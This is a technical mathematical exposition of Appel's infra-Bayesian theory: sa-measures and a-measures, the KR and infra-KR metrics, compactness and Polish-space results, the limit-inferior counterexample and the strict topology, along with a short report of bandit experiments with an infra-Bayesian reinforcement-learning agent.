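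A single bet that always pays ½ is enough to check both bounds. Its value at (m, b) is (p − q)/2 + b, which is at least (p + b)/2, because q ≤ b, and at most p/2 + b. A closed set of sa-measures is therefore compact exactly when this value is bounded above on the set. The value is positive for every sa-measure except (0, 0).

### Convergence that the KR metric misses

Appel first put the KR metric on signed measures and later replaced it with weak convergence. On a compact space, the two agree for probability distributions but not for signed measures.

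On the interval from 0 to 1, let mₙ be n times the point mass at 1/n² minus n times the point mass at 0. A 1-Lipschitz payoff changes by at most 1/n² between these points, so its expectation under mₙ is at most n · 1/n² = 1/n. The payoff f(x) = x reaches this bound, so mₙ is at KR distance 1/n from the zero measure. But the square root of x, which is bounded and continuous on this interval, has expectation n · 1/n = 1 under every mₙ and 0 under the zero measure. The sequence therefore converges to zero in the KR metric but not weakly.

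The square root is not Lipschitz, but we can approximate it by a Lipschitz function g that rises linearly from 0 to s as x goes from 0 to s² and equals the square root from there on. The Lipschitz constant of g is 1/s, and g differs from the square root by at most s/4. If a signed measure is at KR distance r from zero, the expectation of the square root is therefore at most r/s + (p + q)s/4 in absolute value. If p + q is bounded along a sequence, we can fix s small enough to make the second term small, and the first term then goes to 0 as r does. In the example, r is 1/n and p + q is 2n, so the bound is at least √2 for every s.

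The same reasoning works for every continuous payoff on a compact space, because Lipschitz functions approximate each one uniformly. KR convergence therefore implies weak convergence as long as the total of positive and negative mass stays bounded.

The sa-measure inequality gives that bound whenever b is bounded. In the example, mₙ has negative mass n and needs a constant of at least n, so if b is at most 100, only the first 100 terms are allowed. In general, if a sequence of sa-measures converges in the KR metric and its constants converge, then the constants are bounded, and so is q. The KR metric allows the constant payoff 1, so p − q also converges, which bounds p. The sequence therefore converges weakly.

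The KR distance plus the difference in b is therefore a usable distance between sa-measures. The difficulty arises in the larger space of all signed measures, where Appel's proofs separate a point from a set. These proofs assume that m(f) is continuous in m for every continuous payoff f. That is true under weak convergence, but under the KR metric it holds only if f is Lipschitz.

### Upper completion and minimal points

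The upper completion of a set B consists of all sums of a member of B and an sa-measure. Taking the upper completion does not change any worst-case value, because an sa-measure gives a nonnegative value to every payoff function that ranges between 0 and 1.

If B is a closed set of sa-measures, then adding every sa-measure to every member of B gives a closed set. This needs proof because the sum of two closed sets is not always closed. In the plane, for example, the points with x > 0 and y ≥ 1/x form a closed set, but adding the horizontal axis to it gives the open region y > 0. Suppose a sequence of sums from B and the set of sa-measures converges. Then their values for the bet that always pays ½ are bounded. Each value is the total of two nonnegative values, one for the member of B and one for the added sa-measure, so these are bounded too. By the compactness result, both parts converge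 along a common subsequence. Their limits belong to B and to the set of sa-measures, and they add up to the limit of the sums.

If B is nonempty, closed and convex, its upper completion contains every point that we could add without lowering any worst-case value. Suppose M is an sa-measure outside the upper completion. Because the upper completion is closed and convex, the Hahn–Banach theorem gives a continuous linear function φ whose value at M is lower, by a fixed margin, than all its values on the upper completion. φ cannot be negative at any sa-measure. Otherwise, we could add a large multiple of that sa-measure to a member of B and get a point in the upper completion where φ is lower than at M.

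This is enough to turn φ into a bet. Let δₓ be the point mass at x, and let c = φ(0, 1). Both (δₓ, 0) and (−δₓ, 1) are sa-measures, so φ(δₓ, 0) ≥ 0 and φ(−δₓ, 1) = c − φ(δₓ, 0) ≥ 0, which gives 0 ≤ φ(δₓ, 0) ≤ c. If c were 0, φ would be 0 everywhere and could not separate M from B. So c > 0, and f(x) = φ(δₓ, 0)/c is a continuous payoff with values from 0 to 1. Since φ(m, b) = c(m(f) + b), the value of this payoff at M is below its worst case over B, so adding M to B would lower that worst case.

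A nonempty upper-complete set B is never compact, because it contains points with arbitrarily large masses and constants. These points never lower a worst-case value, so the theory places its compactness conditions on the minimal points instead. A point of B is minimal if it is not the sum of a point of B and a nonzero sa-measure. In the upper completion of the coin range from 0.3 to 0.6, the minimal points are the original distributions with b = 0.

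Every point M of a nonempty closed set B is the sum of a minimal point and an sa-measure. Appel proved this with Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, and thought it might be possible to avoid the full axiom. A direct argument uses the bet that always pays ½. The points of B from which we can reach M by adding an sa-measure form a closed set. None of them gives the bet a higher value than M does, so the set is compact, and some point M₀ in it gives the bet the lowest value. M₀ is minimal, because if it were the sum of another point of B and a nonzero sa-measure, that other point would also be in the set and would give the bet a lower value.

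We can therefore compute every worst-case value from the minimal points alone. Two nonempty closed convex sets give each payoff the same worst-case value exactly when they have the same minimal points.

### The conditions on a set

In this setting, an infradistribution is a set H that satisfies the conditions below. Each corresponds to a property of the functional h.

| Condition on H | What it does for h |
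|---|---|
| Nonempty | h(f) is finite for payoffs from 0 to 1 |
| Closed and convex | h is concave, and together with upper completeness we can recover H from h |
| Upper-complete | h(f) is −∞ if f takes any value below 0 or above 1 |
| No minimal point has negative mass | h is monotone |
| The masses of the minimal points have a common bound L (for a "bounded" infradistribution) | h is Lipschitz with constant L |
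| A weaker alternative to the bound, stated directly for h | h is uniformly continuous |
| The greatest lower bound of b is 0, and that of m(1) + b is 1 | h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 |

The value −∞ comes from the added points. If f(x) is greater than 1 at some x, adding n(−δₓ, 1) to a member of H changes its value on f by n(1 − f(x)), which falls without limit as n grows. If f(x) is negative, adding n(δₓ, 0) has the same effect.

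Without the condition on negative mass, a better bet can have a lower value. An example is the upper completion of the convex hull of two sa-measures for a coin. One has mass 1 on each side and b = 0, and the other has mass 1 on heads, −0.2 on tails and b = 0.2. The value of a payoff of x on heads and y on tails is then the lower of x + y and x − 0.2y + 0.2. The constant payoffs 0 and 1 have the values 0 and 1, as they should, but a ticket that pays 0.1 on tails is worth 0.1 and one that pays 1 on tails is worth 0.

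A bound L on the masses of the minimal points is enough to put all of them in a compact set, provided that none has negative mass. Fix a minimal point (m, b), and suppose another minimal point (m′, b′) had b′ > b + L. We could then write it as

(m′, b′) = (m, b) + (−m, L) + (m′, b′ − b − L).

The last two terms are sa-measures, and the last is not zero, so (m′, b′) would not be minimal. The constants therefore never exceed b + L, and the compactness result applies.

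The same bound makes h Lipschitz. If two payoffs differ by at most r everywhere, their values at each minimal point differ by at most Lr, and so do their worst-case values. The converse is the hardest part of Appel's proof that sets and functionals correspond. If h is Lipschitz with constant L, then any point of H with mass greater than L is another point of H plus a nonzero sa-measure.

Uniform continuity requires only that for every ε there is a δ such that payoffs within δ of each other have values within ε. This allows the masses of minimal points to be unbounded. Suppose there is only one possible outcome, so that a payoff is a single number t from 0 to 1, and let h(t) = √t. This functional is concave, monotone, normalised and uniformly continuous, but not Lipschitz. Its minimal points are the pairs (λ, 1/(4λ)) with mass λ ≥ ½. The minimum of λt + 1/(4λ) over λ is √t, reached at λ =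 1/(2√t), so the required mass grows without bound as t approaches 0.

The weaker condition matters for mixtures. In the earlier mixture of infinitely many hypotheses, the value of a losing bet diverged because the masses grew without limit. With payoffs from 0 to 1, every hypothesis gives every bet a value from 0 to 1, so the mixture's value is always finite. For a small payoff x on heads, this value grows roughly like a multiple of √x, so the mixture is not Lipschitz, though it is uniformly continuous. A mixture is Lipschitz if the weighted average of the hypotheses' Lipschitz constants is finite.

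A limit of bounded infradistributions can also fail to be bounded. Appel defined the distance between two infradistributions as the largest difference between their values over all payoffs from 0 to 1. The function g from the KR example, read as a functional on a single outcome, is Lipschitz and lies within s/4 of the square root. As s goes to 0, these bounded infradistributions therefore converge to the square root, which is not bounded. The space of all infradistributions is complete under this distance because a uniform limit of uniformly continuous functions is uniformly continuous.

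Rescaling, as in the example of COPY and REVERSE HEADS, normalises any set that satisfies the other conditions, unless h(0) = h(1). In that case the set has a single minimal point, with mass 0 and some constant b, so every bet has the value b. Conditioning on an event of probability 0 fails in a similar way in ordinary probability theory.

### Why Appel gave up this setting

The space of beliefs on the interval is not compact under the distance over all payoffs from 0 to 1, which is an analogue of total variation and shares this drawback with it. Appel wanted a metric that reduces to the KR metric for ordinary probability distributions.

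In December 2020 he switched to payoffs with any bounded range, for three reasons. The first was generality, because ordinary probability theory has expectations for payoffs outside [0, 1]. The second was that signed measures were no longer necessary. If m is not zero, some payoff has m(f) < 0, and a large enough multiple of it makes m(f) + b negative. So the only pairs we can add without ever lowering a value are those with m = 0 and b ≥ 0. Upper completion then just raises b, and we can find a minimal point by lowering b until lowering it further would leave the set. The sets contain only a-measures, for which KR convergence and weak convergence agree.

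Appel considered the behaviour of the theory's operations by far the most important reason. Joining two hypotheses with "and" worked much better with the wider range of payoffs, as did combining beliefs about two separate outcome spaces. He also expected to get a Polish space of beliefs. He tried for about a month to get similar results with payoffs from 0 to 1, then gave up. The KR problem alone would not have forced the change, since the KR distance plus the difference in b already works for sa-measures.

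Appel also listed drawbacks of the change. If an agent's utilities always lie between 0 and 1, values for other payoffs are superfluous. The normalisation also becomes more arbitrary. With payoffs from 0 to 1, it fixes the values of the worst and best bets, but when payoffs can be any size, there is no obvious reason to fix the value of 1 rather than that of −1. And a class of beliefs related to proper scoring rules, which reward honest probability estimates, behaves well only in the older setting. Appel recalled that he and Kosoy had changed their choice of upper completion about three times. His 2022 correction covers both ranges of payoffs, but leaves open whether the space of beliefs for payoffs from 0 to 1 is always Polish.

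## Infradistributions on a Polish space: the metric of December 2020

Suppose an agent knows only that the outcome is a positive integer. Its credal set contains every distribution on the positive integers, so the value of a bet is the greatest lower bound of its payoffs. A bet that pays 1 if the outcome is at most N, and 0 otherwise, is worth 0 however large N is. But as N grows, the bet eventually agrees with the constant payoff 1 on any given finite set of outcomes, and the constant payoff is worth 1.

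This cannot happen on a compact outcome space, because payoffs that converge uniformly on every compact set then converge uniformly everywhere, and the values of a Lipschitz functional converge with them. On the natural numbers and the real line, uniform convergence on every compact set does not imply uniform convergence everywhere. On the real line, bounded continuous payoffs can also be too steep for Lipschitz functions to approximate uniformly. For example, sin(x²) swings between −1 and 1 over ever shorter intervals as x grows, so its supremum distance from any Lipschitz function is at least 1.

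Appel's December 2020 definition restores enough of the lost compactness by ruling out beliefs that are too uncertain about remote outcomes.

### Compact almost-supports

A compact set C of outcomes is an ε-almost-support of a functional h if, for all bounded continuous payoffs f and f′ that agree on C,

|h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ ε · sup |f − f′|.

A functional has compact almost-support if it has a compact ε-almost-support for every ε > 0. Every probability distribution on a Polish space has this property. For example, if each number n ≥ 1 has probability 1/2ⁿ, then the numbers from 1 to 10 have total probability 1 − 1/1,024, so they form a 1/1,024-almost-support. The credal set of all distributions on the natural numbers with mean at most 10 also has the property. By Markov's inequality, each of these distributions gives numbers above 1,000 a probability below 0.01, so the numbers up to 1,000 form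 a 0.01-almost-support. Complete ignorance about the number does not have the property, because for every N, changing a bet that always pays 1 so that it pays 0 above N lowers its value from 1 to 0.

In the December 2020 version, an infradistribution is a functional h on bounded continuous payoffs that is monotone, concave, normalised and Lipschitz and has compact almost-support. The corresponding set H of a-measures is closed, convex, normalised and upper-complete, and its measure parts all lie in one compact set of measures. Upper completion now only raises the constant b, so for each measure m that occurs in H, the allowed values of b form a half-line starting at the largest value of h(f) − m(f) over all payoffs f.

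The condition on the measure parts corresponds to two conditions on h. A set of measures is precompact exactly when their total masses have a common bound and, for every ε > 0, there is a compact set C such that each measure has mass at most ε outside C. If the measure parts of H satisfy this and two payoffs agree on C, then their values at each member of H differ by at most ε times the largest gap between the payoffs, and so do their worst-case values.

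Conversely, let C be an ε-almost-support of h, and let (m, b) be any member of H. Take a payoff that is 0 on C and between −t and 0 elsewhere. Its worst-case value is at least −εt, so its expected value under m is at least −εt − b. Dividing by −t shows that any function that is 0 on C and between 0 and 1 elsewhere has an expected value of at most ε + b/t under m. As t grows, b/t tends to 0, so the mass of m outside C is at most ε. The same calculation with the constant payoff −t shows that no measure in H has a mass above the Lipschitz constant of h. Both calculations need arbitrarily large losses, which the earlier version of the theory did not allow because its payoffs ranged from 0 to 1.

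A single possible outcome already gives useful examples. A payoff is then a number t, a measure is its mass λ, and H is a region of the plane above a convex curve. Consider the region

½ < λ ≤ 1, b ≥ 1/(λ − ½) − 2.

It assigns the value t to a payoff t ≤ 4, and the value t/2 + 2√t − 2 to a larger payoff t. The mass λ stays between ½ and 1, but b grows without bound as λ approaches ½. The minimal points of this infradistribution therefore do not lie in a compact set, although their measure parts do.

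### A distance that includes large bets

The 2020 version of the infra-KR metric is

d(h, h′) = the supremum of |h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖)

over all bounded Lipschitz payoffs f. Here Li(f) is the smallest Lipschitz constant of f, and ‖f‖ is the largest absolute value of f, or the least upper bound if f reaches no largest value.

Multiplying a payoff by a positive constant multiplies its worst-case value over a credal set by the same constant. For credal sets, the new metric is therefore equivalent to comparing only KR payoffs, and it agrees with the Hausdorff distance.

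The metric needs the larger payoffs to distinguish beliefs with constants b. For example, with one outcome, the functionals t and min(t, 10) agree on every payoff from −1 to 1, so a comparison limited to the KR payoffs would put these two different beliefs at distance 0.

Distance 0 must also imply equality for payoffs that are not Lipschitz, and this is where almost-supports enter. Suppose h has Lipschitz constant L, C is an ε-almost-support of h, and f and f′ differ by at most δ on C. Then

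|h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ Lδ + ε · sup |f − f′|.

This bound can be proved by clipping, without the selection theorem from topology that Appel used. Let f″ = f + g, where g is the difference f′ − f clipped to [−δ, δ]. Then f″ stays within δ of f everywhere, so passing from f to f″ changes the value by at most Lδ. On C, f″ equals f′, and elsewhere it is no farther from f′ than f is, so passing from f″ to f′ changes the value by at most ε · sup |f − f′|.

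We can keep the payoff sin(x²) on the interval from −100 to 100 and extend it as a constant on either side. The result is Lipschitz with constant at most 200. If that interval is a 0.01-almost-support, the replacement changes the value by at most 0.02. Two infradistributions that agree on all Lipschitz payoffs therefore agree on all bounded continuous ones.

### The same distance between sets

Appel also proved that the metric agrees with the Hausdorff distance between the sets up to a factor of 2. Let the distance between the a-measures (m, b) and (m′, b′) be the KR distance between m and m′ plus |b − b′|, and let r be the resulting Hausdorff distance between H and H′. Then r ≤ d(h, h′) ≤ 2r. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, so d(h, h′) = r.

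Let f be any Lipschitz payoff, and let c = max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖). H contains a point (m, b) whose value m(f) + b is arbitrarily close to the worst case h(f), and H′ contains a point (m′, b′) within r of (m, b), up to an arbitrarily small error. The expected values m(f) and m′(f) differ by at most c times the KR distance between m and m′. Since c ≥ 1, m(f) + b and m′(f) + b′ therefore differ by at most cr, again up to an arbitrarily small error. Hence h′(f) ≤ h(f) + cr. Exchanging H and H′ gives the reverse bound, so d(h, h′) ≤ r.

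The other direction is a version of the minimax argument for credal sets. Fix (m, b) in H. Its distance from a member (m′, b′) of H′ is the largest value of

m′(g) − m(g) + s(b′ − b)

over KR payoffs g and numbers s from −1 to 1. By a minimax theorem, we can choose g and s first and then look for the member of H′ that makes this expression smallest. If s is negative, raising b′ makes it as low as we like. If s is positive, we take s outside a bracket, and the smallest value becomes

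s[h′(g/s) − m(g/s) − b],

which is at most s[h′(g/s) − h(g/s)]. The bet g/s has a size and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s, so this is at most s · d(h, h′)/s = d(h, h′). The case s = 0 follows as a limit. Some member of H′ is therefore as close to (m, b) as the metric promises, up to an arbitrarily small error.

This explains the role of large bets. When s is small, the constant b has little weight relative to the measure, and the bet g/s is large. If the measure parts of two sets differ only at enormous values of b, we can detect the difference only with bets large enough to outweigh b.

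### Limits and the choice of metric on outcomes

The space of infradistributions is complete under this metric. A Cauchy sequence of sets of a-measures has a Hausdorff limit, which is closed, convex and upper-complete. Dropping b never increases distances, so the sets of measure parts also converge. Their closures are compact, and a Hausdorff limit of compact sets is compact, so the limit's set of measure parts also has compact closure. The limit is normalised because the values of the constant payoffs 0 and 1 converge.

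The limit is also Lipschitz. The payoffs in the KR metric include the constant 1, so if two sets are at distance r, their largest masses differ by at most r, and so do the Lipschitz constants of their functionals. With payoffs from 0 to 1, by contrast, Lipschitz functionals could converge to the square root, whose slope is unbounded.

Appel showed that the choice of complete metric on the outcomes affects the distances between beliefs but not which sequences converge, just as on a compact space. On the real line, for example, the KR distance between the point masses at n and n + 1/n is 1/n under the metric |x − y| but 2 under |x³ − y³|. This is consistent with Appel's result because neither sequence of point masses converges under either metric.

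The proof reduces convergence of the unbounded sets to convergence of compact ones. In an infradistribution, the points with b ≤ b* form a compact set, which we call the lower piece, and the set of all measure parts has compact closure. If H₁, H₂, … converge to H, their lower pieces converge to the lower piece of H for every b* ≥ 1, and their sets of measure parts converge too. For compact sets, this convergence does not depend on the metric. We can then choose b* large enough that every measure in H is close to one that H contains at height b*. Above that height, H and all sufficiently late Hₙ are close to the product of the set of measure parts of H and the half-line [b*, ∞). Convergence of the lower pieces and of the measure parts therefore implies convergence of the entire sets.

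This freedom helps when an observation removes outcomes. If L(x) is the probability of the observation given the outcome x, and L is continuous, then the outcomes with L(x) > 0 form an open set. An open subset of a Polish space is Polish, but the old metric may be incomplete on it. Appel capped the old distance d at 1 and replaced it with

d(x, y) · min(1/L(x), 1/L(y)) + |1/L(x) − 1/L(y)|.

On the interval from 0 to 1 with L(x) = x, the points 0.1 and 0.01 are now 90.9 apart. A sequence that approaches the excluded point 0 is no longer Cauchy.

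### Three ways to have no convergent subsequence

Even a single infradistribution H can have minimal points with arbitrarily large b, but we can always approximate it by one whose minimal points have bounded b. We choose a cutoff b*, delete every measure that appears in H only with b above b*, and keep the other measures with all their values of b. In the region with the curve 1/(λ − ½) − 2, this removes the masses below ½ + 1/(b* + 2). The result is at distance 1/(b* + 2) from the original, so a cutoff of 98 gives a distance of 0.01.

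A family of infradistributions is b-uniform if, for every ε, there is a single cutoff at which every member is within ε of its truncated version. Appel proved that a family is precompact exactly when it meets this condition and two others. Each family below violates one of the three conditions and satisfies the other two.

| Condition for precompactness | A family that violates it | What grows without bound |
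|---|---|---|
| The Lipschitz constants have a common bound | With one outcome: t for t ≥ 0 and kt for t < 0, with k = 1, 2, 3, … | The mass of the measures |
| For every ε, one compact set is an ε-almost-support of every member | Certainty that the outcome is n, with n = 1, 2, 3, … | The location of the mass |
| The family is b-uniform | With one outcome: min(t, n), with n = 1, 2, 3, … | The constant b |

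To show that the conditions are sufficient, we take any sequence in a family that satisfies them. All its measure parts lie in one compact set of measures. For accuracy 1/k, we truncate every member at a common cutoff. Up to the cutoff height, the truncated sets are closed subsets of one compact space, so some subsequence of them converges. The original sets in that subsequence eventually stay within about 2/k of one another. As in the compactness proof for single distributions, we then use nested subsequences for k = 1, 2, 3, ... to get a Cauchy sequence, which converges because the space is complete.

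Precompactness requires a common cutoff for a similar reason. If a sequence converges to H, truncating H at some cutoff approximates it well. The same cutoff works for all late members of the sequence, because their truncations converge to the truncation of H. A family without a common cutoff would therefore contain a sequence with no convergent subsequence.

### Beliefs that agree on ever more bets

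The family min(t, n) needs only one possible outcome. Let hₙ(t) = min(t, n), which comes from the a-measures (1, 0) and (0, n). The member (1, 0) gives t its full value, and (0, n) gives every payoff the value n. Their convex hull joins them with a line segment, so Hₙ consists of the points with

0 ≤ λ ≤ 1, b ≥ (1 − λ)n.

The functional is normalised, and its Lipschitz constant is 1 for every n.

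For any fixed t, hₙ(t) = t once n ≥ t, so hₙ converges pointwise to h(t) = t, which is certainty of the only outcome. But for t > n, h and hₙ differ by t − n, which the metric divides by t. This ratio approaches 1 as t grows, so the distance between hₙ and h is 1 for every n.

Comparing the sets leads to the same conclusion. H contains only points with mass 1, while Hₙ also contains (0, n). However large n is, moving from (0, n) to H changes the mass by 1.

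A cutoff b* below n leaves only the elements of Hₙ with mass at least 1 − b*/n. The nearest of these to (0, n) is 1 − b*/n away, so the truncated version is at distance 1 − b*/n from hₙ. With b* = 100, the distance is 0.5 for n = 200 and 0.99 for n = 10,000. No single cutoff works for all n, so b-uniformity fails.

The sequence has no convergent subsequence either. Appel proved that if a sequence converges in the infra-KR metric, the value of every bounded continuous payoff converges too. The measures in a convergent sequence have a common bound on their mass and common compact almost-supports, so the clipping bound extends convergence from Lipschitz payoffs to all bounded continuous payoffs. Any limit of a subsequence of hₙ would therefore be h, but every hₙ is at distance 1 from h.

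For credal sets on a compact space, convergence of all worst-case values implies convergence in the metric, but this is no longer true with constants b. Appel noted in 2020 that this converse fails, but still regarded the metric as about as good as one could hope for.

### Which kinds of belief form compact spaces

If the outcome space X is compact, X is an almost-support of every belief on it, so only the mass and b can prevent compactness. Appel distinguished several kinds of infradistribution by their minimal points.

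| Kind | Minimal points | Is the space of all of them compact for every compact X? |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | b = 0 | No, the mass may be unbounded |
| 1-Lipschitz | Mass at most 1 | No, b may be unbounded |
| C-additive | Mass 1 | No, b may be unbounded |
| Cohomogeneous | Mass and b add up to 1 | Yes |
| Crisp | Mass 1 and b = 0 | Yes |
| Sharp | Every probability distribution on one closed set of outcomes, with b = 0 | Yes |

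A C-additive belief assigns each constant payoff exactly that constant as its value, but this does not limit b. For example, a belief about a coin can be built from the a-measures (fair coin, 0) and (certain heads, n). As n grows, the value of each fixed bet converges to its value for a fair coin. But the belief's distance from the fair coin stays at 0.5, because the set still contains the measure for certain heads, with b = n.

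For cohomogeneous beliefs, the mass and the constant b add up to 1, so neither can exceed 1. We can read b as the probability that the experiment never starts and the agent receives a reward of 1 instead.

Crisp and cohomogeneous beliefs satisfy equations between values, such as h(c + af) = c + ah(f) for crisp ones, where c is any constant and a ≥ 0. The values converge whenever the beliefs do, so the limit satisfies the same equations. For sharp beliefs, we use the compactness of the space of closed subsets of X. If every point of one closed set is within r of a second closed set, any distribution on the first is within r of some distribution on the second. A convergent sequence of closed sets therefore gives a convergent sequence of sharp beliefs.

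### A description by open sets

Since every complete metric on the outcomes gives the same convergent sequences of infradistributions, we should be able to describe the topology without a metric. Appel did this with a variant of the Vietoris topology. Each basic open set of infradistributions is defined by a finite list of open sets of a-measures, each with a bound on b. An infradistribution belongs to the basic open set if it intersects every listed set, if we can reach each of its points by raising b from a point in a listed set, and if every measure in the closure of its measure parts occurs in a listed set.

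For example, again with one outcome, the list can consist of the single open set of a-measures with 0.9 < λ < 1.1 and b < 0.1. The resulting collection contains certainty but no hₙ, since (0, n) has mass 0 and so lies outside the open set.

The closure requirement deals with unbounded sets. In the region with ½ < λ ≤ 1, every point has mass above ½, but points with large b come arbitrarily close to ½. If we listed the a-measures with ½ < λ < 1.1 and b < 1, raising b would cover the whole region, yet an arbitrarily small reduction in mass would move some of the region's points outside it. The condition excludes this case because the closure of the measure parts contains the mass ½, which does not occur in the listed set.

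### Finitely many a-measures are enough

If X is Polish, so is the space of infradistributions on X. An agent can therefore have an infradistribution over infradistributions. The proof shows that the space is complete and finds a countable dense set of infradistributions.

To approximate H, Appel truncates it at a cutoff, with an error of at most ε. The part below the cutoff is compact, so finitely many balls of radius ε cover it. Appel then picks an a-measure in each ball from a fixed countable collection, takes the convex hull of these points, and adds the larger values of b. There are only countably many finite lists of points from this collection. The result needs some adjustment so that the constants 0 and 1 keep their values, but infradistributions generated by finite lists still come arbitrarily close to every infradistribution.

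In the region with the curve 1/(λ − ½) − 2, fifty points are enough for an accuracy of 0.01. We take the points on the curve with masses 0.51, 0.52, …, 1. If we increase the mass of any point in the region by at most 0.01 and keep b unchanged, we can reach a point directly above one of the fifty. Under the approximate belief, the value of a payoff is the lowest of fifty linear expressions.

The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* stores its beliefs in this finite form, keeping only the extremal minimal points, those that are not averages of other minimal points. Leaving out the averages does not change any worst-case value.

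The agent builds complex beliefs from simple ones in two ways. For a weighted mixture, it averages every combination of one extremal point from each hypothesis, so hypotheses with three and four points can produce up to twelve. For Knightian uncertainty between the same hypotheses, it takes the union of their points, which gives at most seven. An observation cannot add extremal points, because the update, before rescaling, is linear and maps line segments to line segments. The agent therefore only has to update the points it already has.

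One of the experiments uses such a belief with only two a-measures. Two slot-machine arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also sometimes costs 1,000. The agent averages over which arm is better but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky, so it needs only one a-measure for each kind of world.

When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%. A greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior did as well, but one that gave risky worlds a prior probability of 1% had a rate of 65%. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution increased its regret, which is its shortfall against the best policy for the true world. Its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

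The implementation covers only finitely many outcomes, small hypothesis spaces and problems whose state does not change. Its beliefs are finite, so it does not have to approximate infinite ones. An agent that approximated infinite beliefs would have to account for the size of its payoffs, because with a possible loss of 1,000, two beliefs at infra-KR distance 0.001 can differ by 1 in the value they give a policy.

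### What the correction of 2022 replaced

In April 2022 Appel declared all of these results about the metric obsolete: the equivalence with Hausdorff distance, completeness, independence of the metric on outcomes, the three conditions for precompactness, the compact spaces of beliefs, the Polish property and the description by open sets. He also declared obsolete a related result that identified well-behaved maps from inputs to beliefs with bounded continuous ones. He still considered the theorems correct but thought they were about the wrong notion of closeness. The proof that sets and functionals correspond had a different problem, because it used the wrong topology on payoffs.

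The example min(t, n) illustrates the complaint about the metric. An agent whose rewards never exceed 10 will never face a bet that distinguishes min(t, 10) from certainty, yet under the metric min(t, 10) is as far from certainty as min(t, 1) is. Appel had suspected in 2020 that some change to the metric would make b-uniformity unnecessary, but he expected it to make other conditions much more complicated. The later squared version of the metric gives less weight to differences that appear only at large stakes.

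## The limit inferior on the natural numbers: a functional with no set behind it

A functional on the natural numbers shows the error in Appel's December 2020 proof that sets and functionals correspond. A payoff on the natural numbers is a bounded sequence f(0), f(1), f(2), …, and the functional h assigns it its limit inferior, the smallest number that some subsequence converges to. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has limit inferior 0. Adding or changing finitely many terms makes no difference, so 5, 5, 5, 0, 1, 0, 1, … also has limit inferior 0. As a belief, h is certainty that the outcome is larger than any number we could name, and complete ignorance beyond that.

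This functional has all the basic properties of a worst-case expectation. Raising a payoff cannot lower its limit inferior, so h is monotone. If two payoffs never differ by more than r, neither do their limit inferiors, so h is 1-Lipschitz. The constant payoffs 0 and 1 have the values 0 and 1. h is concave because late enough terms of f and g are never much below h(f) and h(g), so late terms of a blend of f and g are never much below the same blend of h(f) and h(g). The value of a blend can be higher than the same blend of the values. For example, the sequences 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, … both have the value 0, but their average is the constant ½, which has the value ½.

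### No a-measure lies above it

If h came from a set of a-measures, every member (m, b) would satisfy m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every payoff f, but no a-measure does. A payoff that is 0 before n and a positive constant c from n onward has limit inferior c. Its integral under m is c times the mass of the numbers from n onward, which tends to 0 as n grows because m has finite total mass. The inequality therefore requires b to be at least c. Since c can be any positive number, no finite b is large enough.

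The set behind h is therefore empty. The greatest lower bound over an empty set is ∞, so going from h to its set and back gives a functional that assigns ∞ to every bet.

With payoffs from 0 to 1, the round trip fails in a different way. The constant c cannot exceed 1, so the set is no longer empty. It contains (0, 1), which assigns 1 to every payoff. Replacing the terms of any payoff f from n onward with 1 gives a payoff with limit inferior 1, so every member of the set assigns it at least 1. As n grows, that value approaches the member's value for f, which must then also be at least 1. The set therefore gives back the constant functional 1, which assigns 1 even to the payoff 0.

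### What went wrong in the original proof

To recover a functional h from its set of a-measures, we need, for each payoff f and each ε > 0, an a-measure that is at least h everywhere and at most h(f) + ε at f. The Hahn–Banach separation theorem provides a linear functional plus a constant with these two properties. The linear functional is continuous in the topology we chose for payoffs, and the last step is to identify it with a measure.

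Appel used the topology of uniform convergence and assumed that its continuous linear functionals are exactly the finite signed measures. This is true on a compact space, by the Riesz representation theorem, but there are other such functionals on the natural numbers. One comes from the linear rule that assigns each convergent sequence its limit. Another form of the Hahn–Banach theorem extends this rule to all bounded sequences without increasing its Lipschitz constant. The extension gives every finite set of numbers the value 0 and the set of all numbers the value 1. No measure can do this, because the measure of the whole set is the sum of the measures of the single numbers.

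The limit inferior is the lowest value over all such extensions that are monotone. So it does come from a set of linear functionals, but none of them is a measure. We can also add a point ∞ to the natural numbers, which makes the space compact. The payoffs that extend continuously to ∞ are the convergent sequences, and on these h is the expectation under a point mass at ∞, which is not in the original space.

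The limit inferior is not an infradistribution under the 2020 definition, because it lacks compact almost-support. But Appel's argument for recovering a functional from its set used only concavity and continuity under uniform convergence, and the limit inferior has both properties.

### The strict topology

Appel's remedy was to give the payoffs the strict topology, in which a sequence fₙ converges to f if it is uniformly bounded and converges to f uniformly on every compact set of outcomes. For example, the bets that pay 1 on outcomes up to N and 0 above N converge strictly to the constant 1 as N grows, although they do not converge uniformly.

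We can derive this notion by requiring only that the expectations μₙ(fₙ) converge to μ(f) whenever distributions μₙ converge weakly to μ and payoffs fₙ converge to f. Strict convergence of fₙ to f is enough. By Prokhorov's theorem, for every ε some compact set C has probability above 1 − ε under all the μₙ. The difference between μₙ(fₙ) and μₙ(f) is at most the largest gap between fₙ and f on C, plus ε times the largest gap anywhere. The first term tends to 0, and we can make the second as small as we like because the payoffs have a common bound.

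Uniform convergence on compact sets is necessary. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, let fₙ be a narrow spike of height 1 at the point 1/n, so that fₙ tends to 0 at every point. The point masses at 1/n converge to the point mass at 0, but fₙ has expectation 1 under the point mass at 1/n. In general, if the payoffs do not converge uniformly on some compact set, we can pick points of that set where the gap between the payoffs and their limit stays above a fixed positive number, pass to a convergent subsequence, and use the point masses there.

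Now suppose the payoff functions have no common bound. On the natural numbers, let fₙ equal n² at n and 0 elsewhere, so that fₙ converges to 0 on every finite set. Let μₙ give probability 1/n to the outcome n and the rest to the outcome 0. Then μₙ converges to the point mass at 0, but the expectation of fₙ under μₙ is n.

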